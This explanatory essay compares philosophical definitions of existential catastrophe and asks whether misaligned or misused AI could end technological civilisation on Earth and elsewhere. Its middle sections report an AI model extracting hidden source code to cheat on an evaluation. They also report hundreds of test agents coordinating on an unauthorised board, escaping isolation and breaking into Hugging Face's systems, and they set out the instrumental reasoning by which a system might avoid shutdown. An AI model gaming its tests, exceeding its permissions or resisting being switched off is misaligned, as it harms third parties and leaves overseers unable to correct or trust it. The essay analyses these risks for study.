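# Could AI threaten the long-term future of technological civilisation, and not only humanity?

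## What would it mean for AI to threaten civilisation, and not only humanity?

Most writing on the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether humans would survive machines much cleverer than themselves. Whether AI could end or permanently limit a technological civilisation is a different question, and in some cases the two have opposite answers. Our civilisation of power stations, laboratories and libraries, in which machines now do some of the thinking, might continue after humans die out. It might also end while people survive by farming with hand tools. If other planets have civilisations, they may face the same danger.

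Philosophers discuss dangers on this scale under the heading of existential risk. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is an event, from an existential risk, which is the chance of such an event. It also treats extinction as only one form the event could take. Philosophers disagree about what the other forms are and whose extinction is at issue. These disagreements matter a great deal for AI because, unlike an asteroid, it could leave successors to humanity.

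### The basic terms

A technological civilisation is a society, biological or machine, that sustains industry and science and can pass them on. The last condition matters because, as Ord (2020) points out in *The Precipice*, even a crude iron shovel would be out of reach if every generation had to learn everything afresh. A few thousand survivors who can keep a power station running, but cannot train anyone to replace them, have only the remains of a technological civilisation and will soon lose those too. The term implies no praise. It excludes a happy society of hunter-gatherers but includes a society of machines that mines ore, runs experiments and builds its own next generation, whether or not that society is desirable.

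Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for action. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because chess requires only one narrow kind of thinking. The definition refers to "its makers" rather than humans so that it can apply on any planet.

Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. It differs from AI that merely fails at its task and from AI that people misuse. A system that designs a plague at a terrorist's request is an example of misuse, because it does what its user wants. Great intelligence may not protect against bad goals. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals are not tightly connected, so a superintelligence could have almost any aim, however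 strange or dangerous it looks to its makers.

### Three things that could be at risk

AI could endanger the human species, the civilisation that began on Earth, or technological civilisations in general.

The human species is much older than its civilisation, though the two are easy to confuse because they now exist together. Ord puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years and the beginning of farming at about 10,000 years ago, so the species lived without agriculture for about 95% of its existence. It could presumably live that way again. Civilisation may also be able to continue without humans. If AI systems came to run mines, factories and laboratories without human help, the civilisation that began on Earth could continue as a machine successor, meaning an AI civilisation that goes on after its biological makers have died out or lost all influence.

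Earth's technological civilisation is the only one known, but AI might threaten such civilisations in general in two ways. The same danger might arise independently wherever anyone builds AI, or AI from one planet might reach the others. Ord opens a chapter with a passage from the astronomer Carl Sagan that describes the first possibility: intelligence evolves on many worlds, science gives each the means of destroying itself, and some civilisations set limits and survive while others perish. The second possibility could fall under what Bostrom calls risks of "cosmic scope", a category he mentions in a note but does not pursue. These risks would destroy the capacity of everything in our future light cone (the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever affect) to produce intelligent or self-aware beings.

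Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, observes that most people take human extinction to mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, while many futurists use "humanity" for our species together with any successors, including wholly non-biological ones. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen even though one wants to preserve the species and the other may not mind its disappearance, or may even favour replacing it with something supposedly better.

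Torres had earlier defined terms for this in Salon (2023). Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out for good. Final extinction happens if our species also has no successor. Normative extinction happens if successors exist but lack an attribute they ought to have. An AI disaster could cause terminal extinction without final extinction, which an asteroid could hardly do.

### Bostrom's definition and his four classes

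The most widely used definition comes from Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could ruin for good most of "its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and a note defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He does not define humanity as a species because biological classification has no obvious connection with what people have reason to value. He adds that descendants who had changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us might be a very good development, and that permanently preventing all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

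This definition makes Bostrom's "humanity" close in meaning to "technological civilisation", with the odd consequence that a society of machines doing science would be part of humanity. But he returns to the older, biological meaning when he discusses whether a new intelligent species might one day evolve to fill the niche left by "an extinct humanity". By his own definition, that species would also be humanity, since it would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth.

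He divides existential risks into four classes based on their relation to technological maturity, which means having capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop and deploy these capabilities quickly, even if it chooses not to use them all.

In Bostrom's scheme, "human extinction" means extinction before technological maturity. If a civilisation reaches maturity, realises a reasonably large part of its potential and dies out only when the universe runs out of usable energy, he calls that an existential success rather than a catastrophe.

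Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It might lose much of its technology and never regain it (unrecovered collapse), stop advancing somewhere a little above the present level (plateauing), or rise and fall repeatedly (recurrent collapse). None of these is easy to bring about. After a nuclear war people would probably rebuild in time, so anyone who predicts an unrecovered collapse has to explain what would stop them. Bostrom's suggestions include the destruction of some critical resource and an unforgettable discovery that lets tiny groups bring civilisation down. Recurrent collapse needs an even more specific cause. It must be strong enough to wreck global civilisation each time but too weak to kill everyone, and it must keep working even though each new civilisation could learn from the ruins of the last. Plateauing could come from a stable world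 regime that blocks further technological change.

In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed": only a small part of the possible value comes about, and nobody can feasibly correct this later. In Bostrom's example, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but the machines, because of how they were built, have no conscious experience. The resulting civilisation might be immensely rich and capable without anyone in it experiencing anything. He also allows for a future with plenty of conscious experience, but of poor quality. Another variety, ephemeral realisation, starts well and then decays, for instance because rival factions or competing machine intelligences gradually destroy what was good about it.

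In subsequent ruination, a mature civilisation has good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom thinks this may be very unlikely if the civilisation got its initial arrangements right. It would have colonies that no single planetary disaster could reach, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. He suggests the main remaining danger might be hostile intelligence from outside.

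Only the first class requires that Earth's intelligent life disappear, yet Bostrom noted in 2013 that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone. He reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical, but warns that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. In support he cites an informal poll, mainly of academic experts, with a median answer of 19 per cent. But that answer was the probability that the human species goes extinct by the end of the century, which differs from existential risk as he defines it. It leaves out collapse and stagnation, and would include a takeover by flourishing machine successors.

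### From the human species to sentient life

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) develops a definition by correcting a simple one. Under that simple definition, Candidate Definition 1.1, an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species.

This has two faults. The first is that humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the catastrophe must lie in going extinct early. Greaves therefore adds "premature". The second is that it refers only to the human species. Greaves asks what makes human extinction worse, from an impartial point of view, than the loss of another species. Her answer is that humans have a higher capacity for well-being than most animals, and that they have the intelligence that has let them raise their numbers and living standards enormously and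 might one day let them settle other parts of the universe. If another type of entity had both properties, its replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe. Her examples are genetically enhanced descendants, artificial intelligence and a competitor species that arises by mutation.

Greaves's replacement, Candidate Definition 1.2, says that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She specifies where life originated rather than where it lives because people might settle other planets, where life is just as good, before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Earth would then be empty, but intelligent, sentient life would not have ended. If the definition didn't mention Earth at all, the death of everything on Earth would not count as a catastrophe as long as an unrelated alien civilisation existed on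 the far side of the universe. Greaves is concerned with how much value an event destroys, and aliens who were there anyway do not reduce that amount.

For AI, the most important word in this definition is "sentient", which means capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Without it, a civilisation of unfeeling machines doing science would count as the survival of everything the definition is meant to protect. Greaves adds in a note that non-sentient AI might take over, let humanity die out, and then create great numbers of other beings with excellent lives. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe, because the underlying aim is for many beings to live well throughout the long future. "Intelligent" and "sentient" describe the most likely way to achieve that aim.

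Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. His extinction category does not mention sentience, so unconscious machines that do science would count as a continuation of Earth-originating intelligent life. He covers them under flawed realisation instead. Applying Greaves's definition requires knowing whether the machines feel anything, while applying Bostrom's requires assessing the future as a whole. Both would be hard to do from the outside, and there is a separate dispute about whether a machine successor would have any value.

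### Humanity's potential, and who judges it

Greaves thinks Candidate Definition 1.2 is too narrow for general use because it leaves out disasters that kill few people or leave many survivors but still ruin the future. She gives three examples: a war or pandemic after which a few survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that Earth can permanently support far fewer people.

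Ord's definition covers all of these. He defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *The precipice* sorts the catastrophes that would destroy it by what becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation after an unrecoverable collapse, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which humanity is "locked into a failed world with no way back". Lock-in here means a state of affairs so stable that no later generation or agent can change it. Greaves considers Ord's definition and Bostrom's essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately only because an extinct humanity has no potential, and he too uses "humanity" as shorthand for something wider than the species.

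Defining "potential" as the value of the best future that remains possible fails, as Greaves shows with an imagined case. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology and structure make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1 per cent chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still possible, so by this definition nothing has been lost, though most people would say that nearly everything has. The natural remedy is to weight each possible future by its probability, which makes "potential" another name for expected value.

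Greaves writes the resulting test as an inequality. Let V be the value of how the world goes, and let E[V, p] be its average under the probabilities p that fit the available evidence. Let p_C be those probabilities on the supposition that event C happens, and p_X the same on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]),

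where α is a large fraction, perhaps 90 per cent, though Greaves says that 50 would also be reasonable. The left side is what C costs. The bracket on the right is what sudden extinction would cost, so the test asks whether C is nearly as bad as that. Some invented numbers show how it handles the dictatorship. Say that the future is worth 100 units on average before the takeover and nothing after extinction, that life under the regime is worth 5, and that a successful revolt would restore the full 100. After the takeover the average is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The takeover costs about 94 units, which exceeds 90, and so it counts even with the way out left open.

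In another case, the dictators have used AI to make their rule permanent, but only their inner circle knows. Everyone else keeps hoping until they find out years later. Greaves wants the takeover to count as the catastrophe and the discovery only as news of it, so she reads the supposition "C happens" causally, asking what C would bring about and ignoring what C would be evidence for. An uncomfortable consequence is that an existential catastrophe could already have happened to people who don't know about it and whose hope is reasonable given their evidence.

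Every part of the inequality is exact except V, which is where Torres's 2015 complaint applies. Torres found two senses of "existential risk". One is a risk to the survival of our species, which is a matter of objective fact. The other, Bostrom's, is "thoroughly normative", because somebody has to say what our potential consists in. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond present human nature, may look for ever more productivity, growth and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist may think life will reach its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. No fact settles their disagreement. Torres also objected to "intelligent life", asking whether chimpanzees that outlived us would qualify. Bostrom's note on language, science and cumulative culture partly answers this second objection, but not the one about "potential".

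Each sense has a counterexample. Suppose that over millions of years our descendants evolve into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* is then extinct, which is an existential catastrophe on the species definition. That seems absurd, and Torres calls it the Problem of Good Extinction. Bostrom's definition faces the Problem of Bad Extinction. Suppose engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, and the copy multiplies. The copies improve themselves until they are superintelligent, but keep the extremist's beliefs. They kill everyone, then spread through the cosmos, master every technology and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has not ended, nor has it fallen short of its potential on a transhumanist view of potential, so under his definition no existential catastrophe has taken place.

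Torres tentatively defined the group at risk as our current population or "any future population that we care about". This gives the intended answer in both stories, but it does so by leaving the disputed question to whoever "we" are, and that presumably includes people who would welcome a machine successor.

The complaint is correct but limited, and Bostrom largely concedes it. He says that extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while the criteria for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on values. He replies that useful concepts often depend on values. People disagree about whether some states are democracies, for example, but they don't need a theory of politics to see that a jar of pebbles is not one. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would remove the disagreement. People with different values would agree on which events count,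 but they would then argue about how bad those events are.

"Technological civilisation" is a descriptive term. An observer could in principle establish whether a society sustains industry and science and passes them on without judging whether its existence is good. Such a finding would therefore not settle whether anyone should be glad that the society exists.

### Five outcomes

The table applies the definitions to five possible permanent outcomes of an AI catastrophe. The last column covers the descriptive question about the civilisation that began on Earth. "Machines gone" means that no machine industry remains that can power, repair and reproduce itself without its makers. A few surviving satellites would not count as such an industry. A civilisation is "limited" if it continues but can never get near technological maturity or can never change its course.

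| Outcome | Greaves 1.1: human species extinct | Bostrom | Greaves 1.2: intelligent, sentient life from Earth extinct | Ord: potential destroyed | Technological civilisation from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and machines both gone | Catastrophe | Catastrophe (extinction) | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Ended |
| Humans gone, non-sentient machines spreading | Catastrophe | Catastrophe (flawed realisation) | Catastrophe, unless the machines create beings with good lives | Catastrophe, if the machines bring about little of value | Continues |
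| Humans gone, sentient machines flourishing | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe, if "humanity" includes successors | Continues |
| Humans alive, advanced technology gone for good | No catastrophe | Catastrophe (permanent stagnation) | No catastrophe | Catastrophe (unrecoverable collapse) | Ended |
| Humans alive under a permanent AI-run order | No catastrophe | Depends on the order | No catastrophe | Depends on the order | Continues, perhaps limited |

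Every column agrees only where humans and machines have both gone. In Torres's vocabulary that is terminal and final extinction together.

The four definitions conflict most sharply with the descriptive test over the non-sentient machines. All four treat the machines' spread as a catastrophe, at least in the usual case, but by the descriptive test civilisation survives and may be growing faster than ever. Threats to civilisation therefore don't include every threat to humanity, because an event can destroy everything that Bostrom, Greaves and Ord hope to protect and leave industry and science intact.

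If humanity dies out but sentient machines flourish, only the species definition counts the outcome as an existential catastrophe. Torres's 2025 article helps explain why that verdict still appeals to many people. It distinguishes Going Extinct, the process with its suffering and about eight billion early deaths, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Under Bostrom's definition and Greaves's second candidate, only the condition that follows matters, and because it includes intelligent, sentient beings, the killing does not count. Someone who thinks the outcome monstrous because of how it came about can still condemn it as murder on a vast scale without calling it an existential catastrophe.

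If advanced technology were lost, technological civilisation would end but people would survive, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Neither of Greaves's definitions of extinction would cover this outcome, although her broader test, based on expected value, would. This is the outcome that a discussion of human survival alone is most likely to miss, and the one that an anarcho-primitivist would welcome.

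Whether a permanent AI-run order would be a catastrophe depends on what the order is like. If it forbids research permanently, Bostrom would class it as plateauing. If it allows technological maturity but wastes the result, he would class it as a flawed realisation. An order that kept the peace, left people free and permitted improvement might not be a catastrophe. But an AI that nobody could ever overrule would make any mistakes in its design permanent. Bostrom illustrates a similar risk with a fully reliable genie that grants humanity any future it wishes for. He warns that people might choose a future that looks best at that moment but is in fact dismally flawed.

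The table has no row for a case in which AI from Earth destroys a civilisation on another planet while life here goes well. Under Candidate Definition 1.2, this would not be an existential catastrophe, because the beings who died did not originate on Earth. Greaves added the word "Earth-originating" so that the existence of distant aliens would not make our extinction look unimportant, but it also stops the definition from counting aliens as victims.

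### The argument in four premises

The case that AI threatens technological civilisation, and not only the human species, can be set out as four premises:

1. Technological civilisations build very capable AI, in the end superintelligence.
2. They lose control of it, or they misuse it.
3. The loss of control or the misuse permanently ends or limits the civilisation.
4. This holds for technological civilisations generally, not only for the one on Earth.

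A person can find each of the premises about building, control and permanence plausible and still think the conclusion more likely false than true, because the conclusion requires all three to hold. As a purely illustrative example, if there is a 90% chance that a civilisation builds such AI, a 50% chance that it then loses control of it or misuses it, and a 50% chance that the damage is permanent, the chance of all three is a little over 20%.

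The premise about control includes misuse because a civilisation can be ruined even if its machines obey perfectly. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technique that is easy to use, does enormous harm and has no effective defence. In any large population, somebody would use it. He says nuclear weapons might have been like that if they had not required fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. An AI that gave many people comparable power could be a black ball without being misaligned.

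The table casts doubt on the premise about permanence. A familiar argument is that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. If it did, and then ran the mines and factories itself, civilisation would continue without the people who built it, which is the outcome in the second or third row. The abilities that would make such a system deadly to humans would also seem to make it good at keeping industry going. The argument therefore supports only a conclusion about people, unless there is also a reason to think that the machines would fail too or that whatever remained would be permanently stuck.

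The premise about generality concerns how widely the other premises hold across civilisations, and it has weaker and stronger versions. Sagan's passage supports a weak version, in which some civilisations get through the dangerous period and others do not. Bostrom raises a stronger one when he says it could turn out that acquiring certain capabilities before enough insight and coordination "invariably spells doom for a civilization". He offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence for it.

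Ord's case relies on details specific to human history. His best-known example is the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the consent of the captain and the political officer would have been enough to fire it. B-59 happened to also carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The story is good evidence that a civilisation's survival can depend on an accident. But accidents would differ from one civilisation to another, so it gives little reason to think that all civilisations meet the same end.

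A strong version of the generality premise needs causes that would operate on any planet, such as competition between rival builders or a difficulty in specifying goals that arises whoever specifies them. Ord notes that farming began independently in several parts of the world, which gives slight support to the idea that such regularities exist, but all of those farmers belonged to one species on one planet. Nobody has yet observed a second technological civilisation, and the only evidence from beyond Earth is the indirect evidence of the Great Silence, the absence of any confirmed sign of one.

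## Would any technological civilisation build AI that it could not control?

Humanity is the only technological civilisation that anyone can study, and it has not yet built superintelligence, so there is no record of a civilisation keeping or losing control of it. The question can only be judged from reasons why control might fail and early evidence from existing AI systems. Some of those reasons would apply to any civilisation, while others depend on how humans live and how they happen to make AI.

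### Why control might fail

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can explain what each line is for, but a modern AI system gets its goals through training. Developers give tasks to a huge network of adjustable numbers, score its attempts, and use an algorithm that changes the numbers to raise the score. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Training cannot distinguish a system that aims at what they want from one that aims at the score, because both get the same score. The two behave differently only when there is a way to raise the score that the developers would reject.

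This already happens on a small scale. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of a test's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. In November the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained that a newer OpenAI model was very good at pleasing an AI grader but poor at working out what its user wanted. That is one person's impression, but it fits the same pattern. Greater ability does not obviously solve the problem, because a more capable system can find more ways to raise its score.

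Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence gives a reason to doubt that most wrong goals would be harmless. Many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, even for a system with no fear of death or love of power. Suppose a system can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among ten others. If its goal ranked the eleven outcomes at random, there would be a ten in eleven chance that the top-ranked outcome required it to keep running. Money and computing power are useful for a similar reason, because they bring more outcomes within reach.

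The weak point of the count is the phrase "at random", because developers try to train systems to accept correction. If they succeed, it doesn't matter what most other goals would favour. We can use the argument to predict how a capable system would behave if its developers got its goal wrong, but not how often they will get it wrong.

Competition could make mistakes more likely. Imagine two companies that are both close to deploying a powerful system. The first to deploy earns 100 and the second earns 10. A catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000, and its probability is 1 per cent if the first system deployed has had careful testing and 5 per cent if it has not. If both companies make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. These invented numbers give a company the following average results:

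| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 45 | −40 |
| Company hurries | 50 | 5 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and end up with 5 each when they could have had 45. But this depends on how large the loss from a catastrophe would be. If it were 2,000, a company with a careful rival would get 35 by being careful and 0 by hurrying, so it would be careful if it trusted its rival to do the same. Companies that take the danger more seriously therefore face a problem of trust, which they have a better chance of solving than the original dilemma.

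Events in 2026 show how hard it is for one AI company to slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, which was examining Anthropic's internal data at the time, found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, did not.

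Oversight may also fall behind. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains that if AI does much of the work of building its successor, the successor arrives sooner and does still more of the work, so each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next. For example, a thorough check that takes three months would be finished in time if a new model arrived every year, but if one arrived every two months, the replacement would start work before the check was done.

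Checks on new AI models are already short. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Oversight is also growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* records a 77 per cent increase in the working time OpenAI staff devoted to safety and alignment between January and September 2026. But from September to October alone, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools, rose by 62 per cent when priced at OpenAI's public rates. Hours of human work and dollars of machine work aren't directly comparable, but the difference in pace is what someone worried about oversight would expect.

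### How capable AI had become by late 2026

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

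The measure is harder to interpret than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human working time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a system than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart can conceal uneven progress. METR also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and scored the model's attempts to cheat.

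Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update added some that call for judgement, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

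Figures from inside AI companies support this. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded by themselves at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The improvement was fast, but these figures imply that the 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work was no more than a few hours, far short of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success and puts the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and finds that the gap is growing.

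Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an ordinary office or laboratory. It is a weaker reason to feel reassured about control, because a system that fails at most long tasks can still cause serious harm through the ones it completes, especially if thousands of copies run at once.

The most important new evidence concerns AI's part in making better AI. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once it reaches "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this means progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR (2026) had already judged in May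 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, partly because of flaws in a staff survey.

By November Anthropic's August statement looked out of date. After 11 weeks' work on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that in October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (the range was 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

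This result calls for caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Naam thinks that much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

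In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

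The assessment supports the premise that civilisations build ever more capable AI, at least for our own civilisation, since AI now seems to be speeding up its own improvement. It gives much less support to the premise about losing control. Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, and METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, the researchers reported "signs of life" in that direction.

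### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest failure of control so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

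The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. This looks like the problem of learned goals on a much larger scale, because a high score had become a reason to do something the developers would have forbidden. Large numbers of agents also cooperated without permission, and a barrier that people had relied on failed.

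The agents were not trying to gain power, however. OpenAI had set them a hacking exercise, so they were already looking for weaknesses to exploit, and about 500 of them did not join in. People found out what had happened and responded, and OpenAI's safety work grew faster afterwards. A civilisation can learn from an accident like this, but a more capable system with a goal beyond a test score might leave its makers unable to investigate.

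### Why some doubt that AI will escape control

David Thorstad, a philosopher, disputes the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. His target in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the claim that self-improving machines would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, for long enough to leave humans far behind. A simple equation shows what has to be true for this to happen. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system. Suppose that the speed of AI research rises in proportion to I^a, as smarter systems do more of the work, and that the difficulty of the next improvement rises in proportion to I^b. Then, with c a constant,

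dI/dt = c · I^(a − b).

If a equals b, the extra research speed offsets the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If a is larger than b by less than 1, intelligence grows by more each year, but by a smaller percentage. If the difference is 1, growth is exponential. If it is more than 1, intelligence in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice means that growth continues until something outside the equation stops it.

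Thorstad gives reasons to think that the exponent is small and that the limits come early. Good ideas become harder to find. By one estimate he uses, keeping up the traditional rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as running a physical experiment, can hold up a process even when every other step has become fast. Chips cannot keep shrinking for ever. Large increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance.

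METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against him. If METR is right about the cause, AI's help has recently more than made up for any rise in difficulty, and METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months. But METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and one year of faster progress at one company cannot establish the exponent. Cotra herself calls the projection of superintelligence within a year a naive extrapolation. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. That would require many developments that neither METR's report nor any benchmark has shown.

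Even if Thorstad is right to doubt explosive growth, superintelligence could still arrive slowly. His argument bears more on whether a civilisation could control superintelligence than on whether it could build it, because slow progress would give overseers time to find and correct mistakes, though they might not use that time well.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the idea of a contest between people and a superior mind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing a method from building useful products and getting people to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations change slowly and take special care where errors can kill. They see the danger more in AI's power over the world than in its intelligence, and think people can limit that power by familiar means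 such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes. On this view, an AI system can be safe to use without having perfect goals. They also argue that competition does not always reward haste, because a company with a bad safety record may lose its customers or its licence.

This argument is a serious answer to the story in which a clever system appears one day and takes over the next. METR's tests of judgement are also consistent with it, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended work. But slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow the companies that build AI. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so no customer or regulator had a chance to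 refuse them. Isolation, an ordinary safeguard of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, failed to contain them.

They could reply that engineers learn from failures, and that better isolation is much more achievable than a flawless artificial mind. This reply is convincing as long as failures stay small enough to learn from. It also does not address misuse, and people can do enormous damage even with a normal technology.

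### Would it happen on other planets?

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks that every technological civilisation faces this danger and that most face it too early. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that other civilisations arise in our galaxy and naturally develop AI, then superintelligence. In his scenario, rival groups turn AI into weapons even before it is superintelligent. Superintelligence may then not need its makers. Rules meant to restrain it come too late, because governments want the advantages of AI and some will break any agreement.

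Garrett's main point is that AI advances faster than space settlement. A civilisation spread over several planets could lose one to AI and learn from the loss, and it could also study dangerous systems on an isolated outpost. But AI depends mostly on computing and data, and it can help to improve itself, while settlers in space need vast amounts of energy, better materials and ways to survive in deadly environments. Garrett therefore expects superintelligence within a few decades and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet only after many decades or even centuries. He expects every civilisation to reach them in the same order, and from this he derives a very short typical lifetime for civilisations. In an article for The Conversation, he adds that a war between competing military AI systems could destroy those systems as well as the civilisation that built them.

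On Earth, superintelligent AI does seem likely to come before space settlement. It is much less certain that this order holds everywhere, because the difficulty of settling space depends on a species' planet and its neighbours. A species whose planet had weak gravity and a habitable neighbour might settle a second world long before it built a good computer. Garrett also observes that AI will probably be a key tool for settling space. If fairly modest AI made the journey easy, a civilisation could spread before it built anything superintelligent. Garrett doesn't estimate how often either would happen, and it would be hard to do so with only our own history to go on.

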